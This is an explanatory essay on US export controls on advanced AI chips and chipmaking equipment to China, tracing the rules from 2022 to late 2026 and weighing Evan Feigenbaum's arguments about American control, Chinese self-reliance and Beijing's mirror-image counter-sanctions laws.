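# Evan Feigenbaum on US Export Controls on Chips and Advanced Technology to China

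## The chip controls and Feigenbaum's place in the debate

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling China the most advanced computer chips or the machines that make them. Such rules, which require a licence to sell certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign buyers, are called export controls. Evan Feigenbaum, vice president for studies at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has written about them as a specialist in Chinese politics and a former State Department official, not as a chip engineer. He treats the controls mainly as economic statecraft, the use of trade and technology to put pressure on other states. His claims are easier to judge with a clear account of the rules, which have changed almost every year.

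### Why chips matter and who makes them

Training and running a large AI model requires huge numbers of simultaneous calculations, which ordinary processors do badly. The specialised chips that do them well contain billions of transistors, and only a few companies can manufacture them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Alan Estevez, who ran the controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, explained the military reason for them in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He expects AI to drive future military operations through autonomous systems and faster command and logistics, and the administration wanted to keep the American advantage there.

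AI chips are a dual-use technology because the same product can serve a shopping site or a weapons laboratory. Washington had tried to separate civilian from military buyers in 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports that shell companies kept buying the banned processors and the university put them into new machines. That failure largely explains why the 2022 rules covered every buyer in China.

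No country holds the whole supply chain. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the leading AI chips. Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, according to one 2022 estimate. Three firms headquartered in the United States dominate chip-design software. Most manufacturing is in Asia. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*, factories in Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan make logic chips, which do the calculating. Memory chips come from South Korea, Japan and Korean-owned plants in China. All these factories depend on chipmaking equipment from American firms, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands. A stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that they can cut everyone else off, and the US controls work by restricting supply at several chokepoints together.

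### How the rules reach one machine

ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i is a lithography machine: it uses deep ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders one.

A licence requirement means that the seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, and wait for an answer before shipping. The outcome depends largely on how the bureau reviews the application. A "presumption of denial" means it starts from a refusal, which makes the requirement effectively a ban, while case-by-case review gives the seller a real chance of approval. Government officials told CSIS for its paper *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that the American threshold for this type of machine is the performance of the NXT:2000i. A machine of that class therefore needs a licence whoever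 in China is buying it.

The buyer's identity starts to matter with an older, weaker model. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is on it. Changxin, a Chinese memory maker, was not on it in September 2025 and could still buy American tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The list covers only the organisations and subsidiaries it names, so restructuring can take a business outside the controls. This happened to Honor when the telecoms company Huawei sold it to a Chinese government consortium in 2020.

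ASML, though, is Dutch, and its lithography machines need never enter the United States. To control them, Washington relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Washington expanded it in December 2024, and a single chip inside a lithography machine can now be enough to bring the whole machine under US law if American equipment helped make that chip, as it does for practically all chips. CSIS thought the rule could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world. Countries with equivalent controls are exempt, so a machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands needs a Dutch licence instead, but the same machine shipped from a third country can need an American one.

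The 2022 rules also forbid American engineers to help with advanced chipmaking in China, even when the equipment they work on is not controlled. Within days of the rules' publication, ASML reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

The Commerce Department announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered finished AI chips, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components China would need to build such equipment itself. A chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to cover chips for data centres but not those in games consoles. The equipment rules applied to the production of logic chips of 14 or 16 nanometres and below. Intel had begun mass-producing the 14/16-nanometre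 generation in 2014, and SMIC had only just reached it.

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in a statement reproduced in CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* that the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The earlier policy let China advance as long as America did too. The new aim gave Washington a reason to hold China where it was, or push it back. The rules even cut SMIC off from older equipment for its 14-nanometre line.

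Nvidia got around the chip threshold almost at once by slowing the data link on its restricted chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test and began to judge chips by their total processing power and their processing power per unit of area. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* recounts that the department also extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries from which chips might reach China. Nvidia responded with another modified chip, the H20.

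The rules of 2 December 2024 restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which designers attach in stacks to AI processors because a processor sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. One industry analyst put this memory at about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. The rules set a presumption of denial for licences to export advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, applied this to the Korean firms through the foreign direct product rule, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. In January 2025 the outgoing administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers.

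President Trump's second administration both tightened and loosened the controls. It added 65 Chinese organisations to the Entity List in March and September 2025, but announced in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August, approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a considerably stronger chip, with 25 per cent going to the United States. A January 2026 rule opened the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. Taking a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the aim of "as large of a lead as possible". The loosening fits better with a rival aim. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America does best when the world builds its AI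 infrastructure on American technology.

The latest policy turn, towards tighter controls, came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In November 2023, three weeks after Washington had blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere in the world, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singapore entity. Four days later Megaspeed, which had no customers and almost no money, became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It then acquired billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence, because it was not officially a Chinese company.

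Chinese companies could also get around the rules by renting, because the rules governed the shipment of chips and the companies could use chips in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. Its stated purpose is to stop remote computing in third countries from circumventing the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million points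 on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim rule, open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

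On 3 December 2026 Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on oversight of the export controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He had resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but had since returned to his post. He conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, telling the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In McGuire's view, Huang did not provide the most important figure, the number of chips diverted. The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

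In early December 2026, China cannot legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, but can apply for the H200. It can rent restricted chips abroad only in modest quantities unless the supplier has a licence. It can still buy ASML's less capable immersion machines, the family that includes the NXT:2000i. McGuire also points out that, even after the November rule, the controls do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass further measures before the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would end sales of all ASML immersion machines to China. Rhodium Group's analysis *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before the hearing, sets out a choice between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them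 strictly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

### Feigenbaum's work

Feigenbaum came to technology controls through Chinese politics, the subject of his doctorate at Stanford. His book *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) is a history of how the Chinese military came to shape the country's economic and technological development. The military approach to technology took form between 1950 and 1969, when China faced its greatest external threat, yet it persisted after the threat had receded. Almost twenty years before the October 2022 rules, David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, singled out US export controls as one of the policy questions the book was relevant to. The history is a reason to doubt that those rules created China's desire to make its own technology.

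By the time the book appeared, Feigenbaum was in government. His official biography, the Carnegie Endowment's *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, lists State Department posts from 2001 to 2009. He covered East Asia on the policy planning staff, then served as deputy assistant secretary for Central Asia and later for South Asia. He also advised Deputy Secretary Robert Zoellick on China. In 2008 he co-chaired the team that took the US-India civil nuclear agreement through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states coordinate their nuclear export controls, so he has direct experience of getting supplier countries to agree on a common rule. He later worked at the Council on Foreign Relations and the consultancy Eurasia Group, and became vice chairman of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, where he co-founded MacroPolo, a venture on the Chinese economy.

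In a mid-2025 podcast interview, Pacific Polarity's *America's Misperception of Asian Challenges and Aspirations*, Feigenbaum described his younger self as "a very conventional China guy" and said that government service had turned him towards the rest of Asia. Much of the argument in Washington is about how strict controls should be. McGuire wants them tighter, while Huang stresses the reach of American technology. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a position between them, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so the United States should pair narrow restrictions with investment in its own innovation. Feigenbaum objects to securitization, the habit of treating economic and scientific matters mainly as questions of national security, and his objection reflects his turn towards the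 rest of Asia. He thinks the habit weakens American influence among Asian governments whose first concern is growth.

His views on the controls come from a handful of texts. The most direct is a *Forbes* essay of 2 August 2024, *How China Wants High-Tech To Power Its Economy To The Top*, which discusses the Entity List and contrasts an American "impulse to control" with a Chinese push to indigenize, or replace foreign technology with domestic technology. *What China Has Learned From the Ukraine War* (Feigenbaum and Szubin 2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay written with a former US Treasury official, deals with economic warfare more broadly. The 2025 interview covers Asian reactions to American policy. The 2003 book and two essays, *The Deep Roots and Long Branches of Chinese Technonationalism* (2017) and *In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019), provide background on technonationalism,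 the belief that technology and industry are foundations of national security and that the state should steer them. All of these texts predate the H200 decision and the remote-access rule, so applying them to the current controls takes some inference.

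## What the controls can achieve: American control against Chinese self-reliance

Feigenbaum's central claim is that the United States and China have little technology left to trade, because American policymakers want to control technology that could strengthen a rival and Chinese leaders want to produce it at home so that no foreign government can cut them off. In a mid-2025 interview with Pacific Polarity, he pictured a Venn diagram of what China wants and what the United States will provide, and said "there's not much left at the center". In *Forbes* in August 2024, he predicted that the balance between American control and Chinese self-reliance would define the technology relationship for the next five years, after three decades of joint development.

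Feigenbaum's claim is about the political direction of both countries, and he does not estimate how many years the controls set China back. If he is right, American leverage will shrink as China needs less from abroad, because both the threat to withhold technology and the offer to sell it will matter less.

### Four policies, one of which needs frontier chips

The *Forbes* essay followed the Communist Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting on economic strategy that promoted the slogan "new productive forces". Feigenbaum read the slogan as four simultaneous policies. China invests in frontier technologies, such as AI and quantum computing, to depend less on foreign suppliers. It applies new technology to old industries. It exports its engineering standards along with its products. And it still makes foreign companies hand over technology and know-how in exchange for access to its market.

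Feigenbaum's example of an old industry is shipbuilding, where Chinese yards already produce more than half of the world's merchant tonnage. Their designers use AI and advanced computing to design components and model how a ship will behave in different seas. They hope to design ships faster and to show customers every part of a vessel before it is built. As an example of standard-setting, he noted in 2017 that China had got three of its own standards for ultra-high-voltage power lines adopted internationally. Competitors who arrive later have to adapt to the existing standard.

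Controls on frontier chips mainly affect the first of these policies. A shipyard's design office needs far less computing power than training a leading AI model does. Chinese standards spread because the home market is huge and exports are growing, and Beijing alone decides what to demand of foreign investors. Feigenbaum thinks upgrading old industries and exporting standards may matter more for Chinese competitiveness than the frontier work does. But if factories come to depend on large AI models, a shortage of chips will hurt them too.

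Scott Kennedy of CSIS also found mixed results after several years of fieldwork. In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) sorts Chinese industries by whether they have succeeded and whether they have disrupted the world market. Electric vehicles are a disruptive success, and pharmaceuticals are a success without much disruption. He calls advanced semiconductors a "disruptive failure" because state support may be distorting the global market without achieving much. Feigenbaum reached a similar verdict in 2025, calling China's semiconductor effort "not so successful" and its electric-vehicle supply chain much more successful. Kennedy is more sceptical about standards. He finds that China has gained influence, especially in mobile broadband, but has not been able to dominate any sector.

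The fourth policy is hard to reconcile with the Venn diagram. Foreign direct investment in China fell by about 28 per cent in the first five months of 2024, but Feigenbaum said Beijing still welcomed foreign firms that could bring technology and skills. A country may want a lot of foreign technology while it is trying to learn to make everything at home.

### How far securitization spreads

Feigenbaum expects American controls to keep widening because nearly all emerging technology is dual-use. If military potential is reason enough to restrict a technology, almost everything qualifies, and he warned that the approach "could expand exponentially". The Pentagon lists Chinese firms with any dual-use capability as "military-linked", even when most of their business is civilian, and American firms go further than the law requires by avoiding partnerships that might get them into trouble later.

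*In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns* (2019) had anticipated the problem. Vice President Mike Pence had just said that Beijing had erased the barrier between civilian and military technology, and that the United States did not want to decouple from China. Feigenbaum called this a contradiction because, if Pence was right about the barrier, Washington should have no interest in letting capital, people, hardware or software flow to China at all.

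Events since 2022 partly support Feigenbaum's view. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces the spread of controls from chips to chipmaking equipment, then to remote computing, and in 2026 to foreign access to the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models. Some of these steps closed loopholes more than they extended securitization, since a Chinese company can run the same calculations on an Nvidia chip whether it rents or buys it. Restricting AI models, however, does extend the controls to something new. But during the trade truce of late 2025, the Trump administration held off on new controls even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). A president who wants a deal can evidently suspend the habit Feigenbaum describes.

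Feigenbaum calls the security argument "a legit debate", because the fast computing that does "amazing things with biomedicine" can also simulate a nuclear weapons test. But he complains that Washington has not worked out how to separate the sensitive fields from the less sensitive ones, and gives cancer research as an example. By his figure, China has 26 or 27 per cent of the world's cancer cases, and its biotech companies, which began by doing contract work for others, increasingly develop their own drugs. He said "we should be thrilled" if somebody cures cancer, and that Americans may lose treatments if the United States opts out of that research.

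Others recommend similar policies. Kennedy proposes "calibrated coupling", which would fine-tune limits on technology transfer to reduce the military risks while maintaining openness in technical standards. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues for selective decoupling, somewhere between containment and full cooperation. Deciding which technologies to restrict is the hard part, and Feigenbaum proposes no test for it. His own example shows the difficulty, because officials can tell a cancer trial from a missile programme but the same processors can serve both. His argument is therefore a strong case for leaving biotechnology open but a much weaker guide to AI chips.

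### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

In his 2017 essay, Feigenbaum dates China's drive for technological self-reliance to the 1950s, which makes it hard to accept the simple version of a view critics often express, that the controls pushed China into making its own chips. After the Soviet Union cut off supplies of key weapons and systems, Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to end their dependence on foreigners for good. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear and missile programmes, argued for investing in the underlying materials and instruments as well as the weapons. In 1961, during a famine, a secret report on Japan's technical progress helped persuade Mao to favour work close to the cutting edge. The 863 Plan of 1986 extended the same thinking to the civilian economy, with civilian scientists and officials leading five of its seven planning groups. The policy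 continued under four leaders after Mao.

The Soviet episode can also support the critics, because a supplier's refusal hardened the leadership's view. Self-reliance was already a goal, and later American restrictions made it a higher priority. In the early 2000s the United States tried to restrict China's access to high-performance processors, and China tried harder to build a chip industry partly as a result, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. Xi Jinping began to warn about reliance on foreigners soon after he came to power, but American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE showed Beijing how serious the threat was, as Phenomenal World (2026) recounts.

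Feigenbaum wrote in 2024 that insulating China from American pressure was "part of the reason" for Xi's emphasis on technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) goes further, arguing that every new control law, including the proposed MATCH Act, defeats its own purpose by strengthening China's commitment to self-reliance.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity in older, "mature" types of chip grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and is now about half of the world total. Much of that growth came before October 2022, in products that the controls largely do not cover. Chinese buyers of these chips are switching to domestic suppliers partly as a hedge against new controls, but also because the government is pressing them to and because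 the domestic chips have improved. The controls therefore seem to be hastening China's move toward self-reliance rather than causing it.

### The chips that Beijing would not buy

If American controls were the main force behind China's push for self-reliance, relaxing them should weaken it. The chip sales of 2025 and 2026 are a rough test of this.

In July 2025 the White House reversed its restriction on the H20, a modified chip Nvidia designed for China. Twenty former security officials and experts objected, calling the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia’s H20 chip will aid China’s military AI*. South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice* reports that Beijing then opened a security investigation into the chip, which amounted to an import ban.

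The stronger H200 met the same response. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan said, "This decision is nuts," according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. PC Gamer's *The US has approved the sale of Nvidia H200 chips* reports that by May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported on 22 May that Nvidia had still earned nothing from them. Trump blamed China's self-sufficiency strategy, while Huang expected Beijing to relent eventually. A month earlier, DeepSeek had announced a move to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang called such a move "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

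Feigenbaum does not appear to have commented on either sale. His interview took place a few weeks before the H20 reversal, and he acknowledged that American negotiators might have offered concessions on export controls at talks in London. Beijing turned down chips it could have had, which is strong evidence of the push to indigenize that he describes. But the sales fit his account of American policy badly, because an administration that licenses chips in return for a share of the revenue is not acting on an impulse to control.

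Feigenbaum's Venn diagram shows a small overlap between the two states but leaves out the companies. Buyers and sellers would overlap a good deal if their governments let them. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese AI firms are short of computing power, and access to Nvidia's chips would help them, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Castro (2026) notes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that even Chinese military bodies have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips in hundreds of cases.

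Beijing's refusal weakens two arguments for looser controls. The first is Huang's, that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Scissors (2026), in *US-China*, replies that Huang fails to grasp Xi's demonstrated intention to depend less on the world. The second is that looser controls would slow China's efforts to replace American chips. Its supporters could answer that the argument was tested too late, after years of controls had led Beijing to distrust American suppliers, and the sales of 2025 and 2026 cannot show whether they are right.

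### How far the controls have slowed China

According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, one goal of the October 2022 rules was to impair China's AI and supercomputing abilities by cutting off its access to high-end chips. How well the rules have worked depends on the measure used.

Chinese output is rising quickly. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and Huawei packages these dies into AI processors. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic suppliers will have 50 per cent of China's AI chip market this year. But the domestic share rises whenever American chips are kept out,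 even if Chinese chips have not improved.

The quality of Chinese chips has lagged. Feith, a former National Security Council official who favours the controls, testified in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and falling further behind. Even the weakened H20 moved data to and from memory faster than any Chinese chip available in 2025, according to an adviser to the research organisation RAND. Imran Khalid reports in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen that may start making 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale this year. TSMC began mass-producing that generation in 2018.

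Khalid also cites an analysis that found Chinese equipment makers far more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discusses reports of a Chinese prototype for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, though a prototype is a long way from a machine that can run day and night in a factory.

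Chinese AI models are closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts the American lead in models at months rather than years. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, which Washington has accused Chinese developers of doing. Another is that Chinese developers have had more computing power than export controls were meant to allow. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have twelve times China's computing capacity in 2027, instead of six, if Washington cracked down on smuggling and remote access and withdrew H200 licences. If American capacity is the same in both cases, those three channels would otherwise supply about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms. Washington has begun to act against such access,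 and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List.

### Gaps in the rules and the value of delay

People who want tighter controls draw the opposite lesson from China's progress, which they blame on loopholes in the rules. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told a House subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball 2025) that China depends on ASML's immersion lithography machines for all of its advanced AI chips. The Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy models such as the NXT:1980i to make older chips, but the firms then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. Tokyo Electron can sell China tools that do the same job as the American ones Washington forbids. Chinese companies can also buy specialised components, including some for extreme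 ultraviolet machines, and build their own equipment. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting the loopholes.

This is a serious challenge to Feigenbaum because it starts from his own premise. If China intends to replace foreign technology whatever Washington does, selling it the machines only helps it do so sooner. The machines also belong in the supposedly empty centre of the Venn diagram. Beijing may not want Nvidia's chips, but Chinese chipmakers badly want the machines to make competing ones.

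Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 compare computing capacity in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
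| Strict enforcement | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. If the critics are right that strictness itself spurs Chinese production, the fair comparison is between deals with slow growth and enforcement with fast growth. The American lead in 2030 would then be five times either way, but in 2027 it would be twelve times with enforcement and seven times with deals. Beijing's rejection of the H200 is also a reason to doubt that deals would keep Chinese production slow. Equipment controls, if they worked, would slow it directly.

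The remaining disagreement is about how much a few years' lead matters. Wessner accepts that controls can delay China, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues only that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. But Castro's *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026) warns that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and favours targeted enforcement instead. Castro's organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, has corporate supporters.

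Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls think this process is months away and could give the leader a decisive advantage, in which case even a short delay is extremely valuable. Huang regards it as another step in AI's ordinary development. Brookings' argument for looser controls also depends on superintelligence not being imminent. Feigenbaum wrote about shipyards, technical standards and seventy years of Chinese policy. On that timescale a lead of two or three years looks small, but he has not said whether AI is an exception.

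## Leverage: how China copied American economic weapons

While Chinese firms were learning to do without American technology, Chinese officials were working out which Chinese exports Americans depended on. Leverage here means a government's ability to change another government's behavior by threatening it with a loss it cannot easily avoid. Feigenbaum told Pacific Polarity that China can use some of its leverage only once. It can use the rest repeatedly until its customers find other suppliers, which may take years.

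Whether an export cut-off gives a country lasting leverage depends mostly on how quickly buyers can find a substitute. Fishman (2026) argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that a true chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, a lack of short-term substitutes and the ability to hurt the target far more than oneself. Chinese medical masks did not meet the second condition. The United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, and American shelves emptied when Beijing kept Chinese output at home. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks, so a second cut-off would have achieved little. A new rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start producing, which gives China plenty of time to make the same threat again.

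### Whose leverage Washington misjudged

In June 2025, an interviewer suggested to Feigenbaum that Washington had underestimated China's hold over critical minerals. Feigenbaum disagreed, saying, "I think it's more that the US has overestimated its own leverage." He thought the Trump administration was particularly guilty of this because it assumed that Beijing wanted to "wheel and deal" as Trump did. Beijing had also had years to prepare since Trump's first term.

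A government that has underestimated its rival needs new suppliers, but one that has overestimated itself also needs to stop making threats that will not work. Trump's tariffs are the best evidence for Feigenbaum's view. Trump expected other countries to give in because America has the biggest market in the world, but Fishman points out that the country buys only about 13 per cent of global imports. China's total exports set a record in 2025 even though its exports to the United States fell sharply.

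Others think Washington had the leverage and failed to use it. *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) lists China's dependence on imported energy, advanced technology and the dollar, and criticises American governments for never preparing to exploit it. Fishman also believes Washington now underrates its position. In 2018 the first Trump administration cut ZTE off from Qualcomm's chips and other vital parts, and within weeks the company had ceased its main operations. Fishman thinks Washington has since lacked the willingness to bear economic pain. This is compatible with Feigenbaum's judgement if leverage includes the will to use it. By that definition, an administration that retreats whenever markets fall has less leverage than the chokepoints it controls would suggest.

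### From unofficial boycotts to a copied toolkit

For years Beijing punished other countries without admitting it. Feigenbaum and Szubin recall that Norway's salmon exports to China collapsed after the dissident Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. In 2017 China closed 90 supermarkets owned by the Korean company Lotte, officially for "fire safety", after Lotte helped South Korea deploy an American missile defence system. Because Beijing never called these measures sanctions, it could ease or tighten them without explanation and keep insisting that only the UN Security Council had the right to impose sanctions.

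From 2020 Beijing wrote such powers into law. Feigenbaum and Szubin describe the result as a set of copies of the main American weapons.

| American instrument | Chinese counterpart | What the Chinese version does |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Unreliable Entities List (2020) | Restricts trade, investment and travel for foreign firms that cut off Chinese companies or harm China's interests |
| Targeted sanctions on officials | Asset freezes and visa bans (from 2020) | Punishes Western officials who criticised Beijing over Xinjiang and Hong Kong |
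| Extraterritorial sanctions and export controls | Hong Kong national security law (2020) | Covers acts outside China, and makes it an offence to implement foreign sanctions against China or Hong Kong |
| The president's broad sanctions powers | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Lets officials penalise foreigners who help carry out measures against China |

In The China Project's podcast interview *China and the Ukraine War* (2023), Feigenbaum called the Chinese list a "mirror image" of the American one. The match is inexact, since the American list restricts buyers and the Chinese one mainly punishes companies that refuse to sell. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also borrows from Canadian and European "blocking" laws, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Feigenbaum and Szubin wrote that the law made such compliance on Chinese soil a crime, but Morrison Foerster's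 *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes it as working through government countermeasures and private lawsuits.

Beijing made a much closer copy in October 2025, after their essay, when it announced that foreign companies would need its approval to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), this was China's first version of the foreign direct product rule, and Beijing modelled it on the American chip controls.

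### The firm that must obey both sides

Feigenbaum calls the consequence for companies an "inherent dual compliance problem". A case brought by Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, shows how it works. In July 2023 Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks to pay a Hong Kong company for oil, but the banks never completed the transfers. Seven months later the US Treasury sanctioned the Hong Kong company as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The banks then told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury's sanctions office.

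Haiyue, which is not under sanctions itself, sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in early 2026. It wants the whole sum back with interest, arguing that the banks helped carry out discriminatory measures against a Chinese company. The banks would have risked punishment in the United States if they had paid out the money after the designation. Both cases were still pending in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

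Feigenbaum said in 2023 that Beijing had not yet "pulled the trigger" on its new laws but that he expected it to. It did so on 2 May 2026, when the Commerce Ministry forbade everyone in China, including foreign companies' local subsidiaries, to comply with American sanctions on five refineries that Washington accuses of buying Iranian oil. A bank in Shanghai can now face a fine and a lawsuit if it closes a refinery's account, but it risks trouble with the US Treasury if it keeps the account open.

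One way out is for a company to ask the ministry for an exemption, which Fortune (2026) reported it may get if it can show exceptional hardship. Another is for banks to settle payments in yuan, which American officials find harder to see. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the ministry took five years to issue its first order of this kind, and that Beijing has used its retaliatory powers sparingly. Beijing may be holding back because, as Feigenbaum and Szubin had suggested, aggressive enforcement could drive away foreign business and capital.

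The blocking laws are a poor response to the chip controls because a Chinese court, though it can make a bank's local subsidiary pay damages, has no way to force a Dutch factory to ship a lithography machine.

### What Beijing learned from the sanctions on Russia

Russia had the world's tenth largest economy when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Feigenbaum and Szubin write that in one weekend Western governments went through stages of escalation that had taken 18 months in the sanctions campaign against Iran. Before then, Chinese leaders could tell themselves that the West reserved its harshest sanctions for small economies.

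Moscow had prepared for this by building up reserves of $631 billion and cutting the dollar's share of them to 16 per cent. But it had moved much of the money into euros, pounds, yen and Canadian dollars, whose issuers joined the freeze, and it lost access to about $300 billion. Russia also had its own card network, Mir, but banks in Turkey, Vietnam and three Central Asian countries dropped it after the US Treasury warned that working with Mir would count as evading sanctions.

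China would find it even harder than Russia to protect its reserves from sanctions. Russia could hold renminbi, but China cannot hold reserves in its own currency, and the other economies large enough to absorb its reserves all took part in the sanctions on Russia. China has built a payment system, CIPS, to settle trade in renminbi. In March 2022, CIPS had 1,304 participating institutions, about a tenth as many as SWIFT, the messaging network that banks worldwide use to arrange payments. Feigenbaum concluded that a country can make itself less vulnerable but full protection is "almost impossible", even for an economy of China's size.

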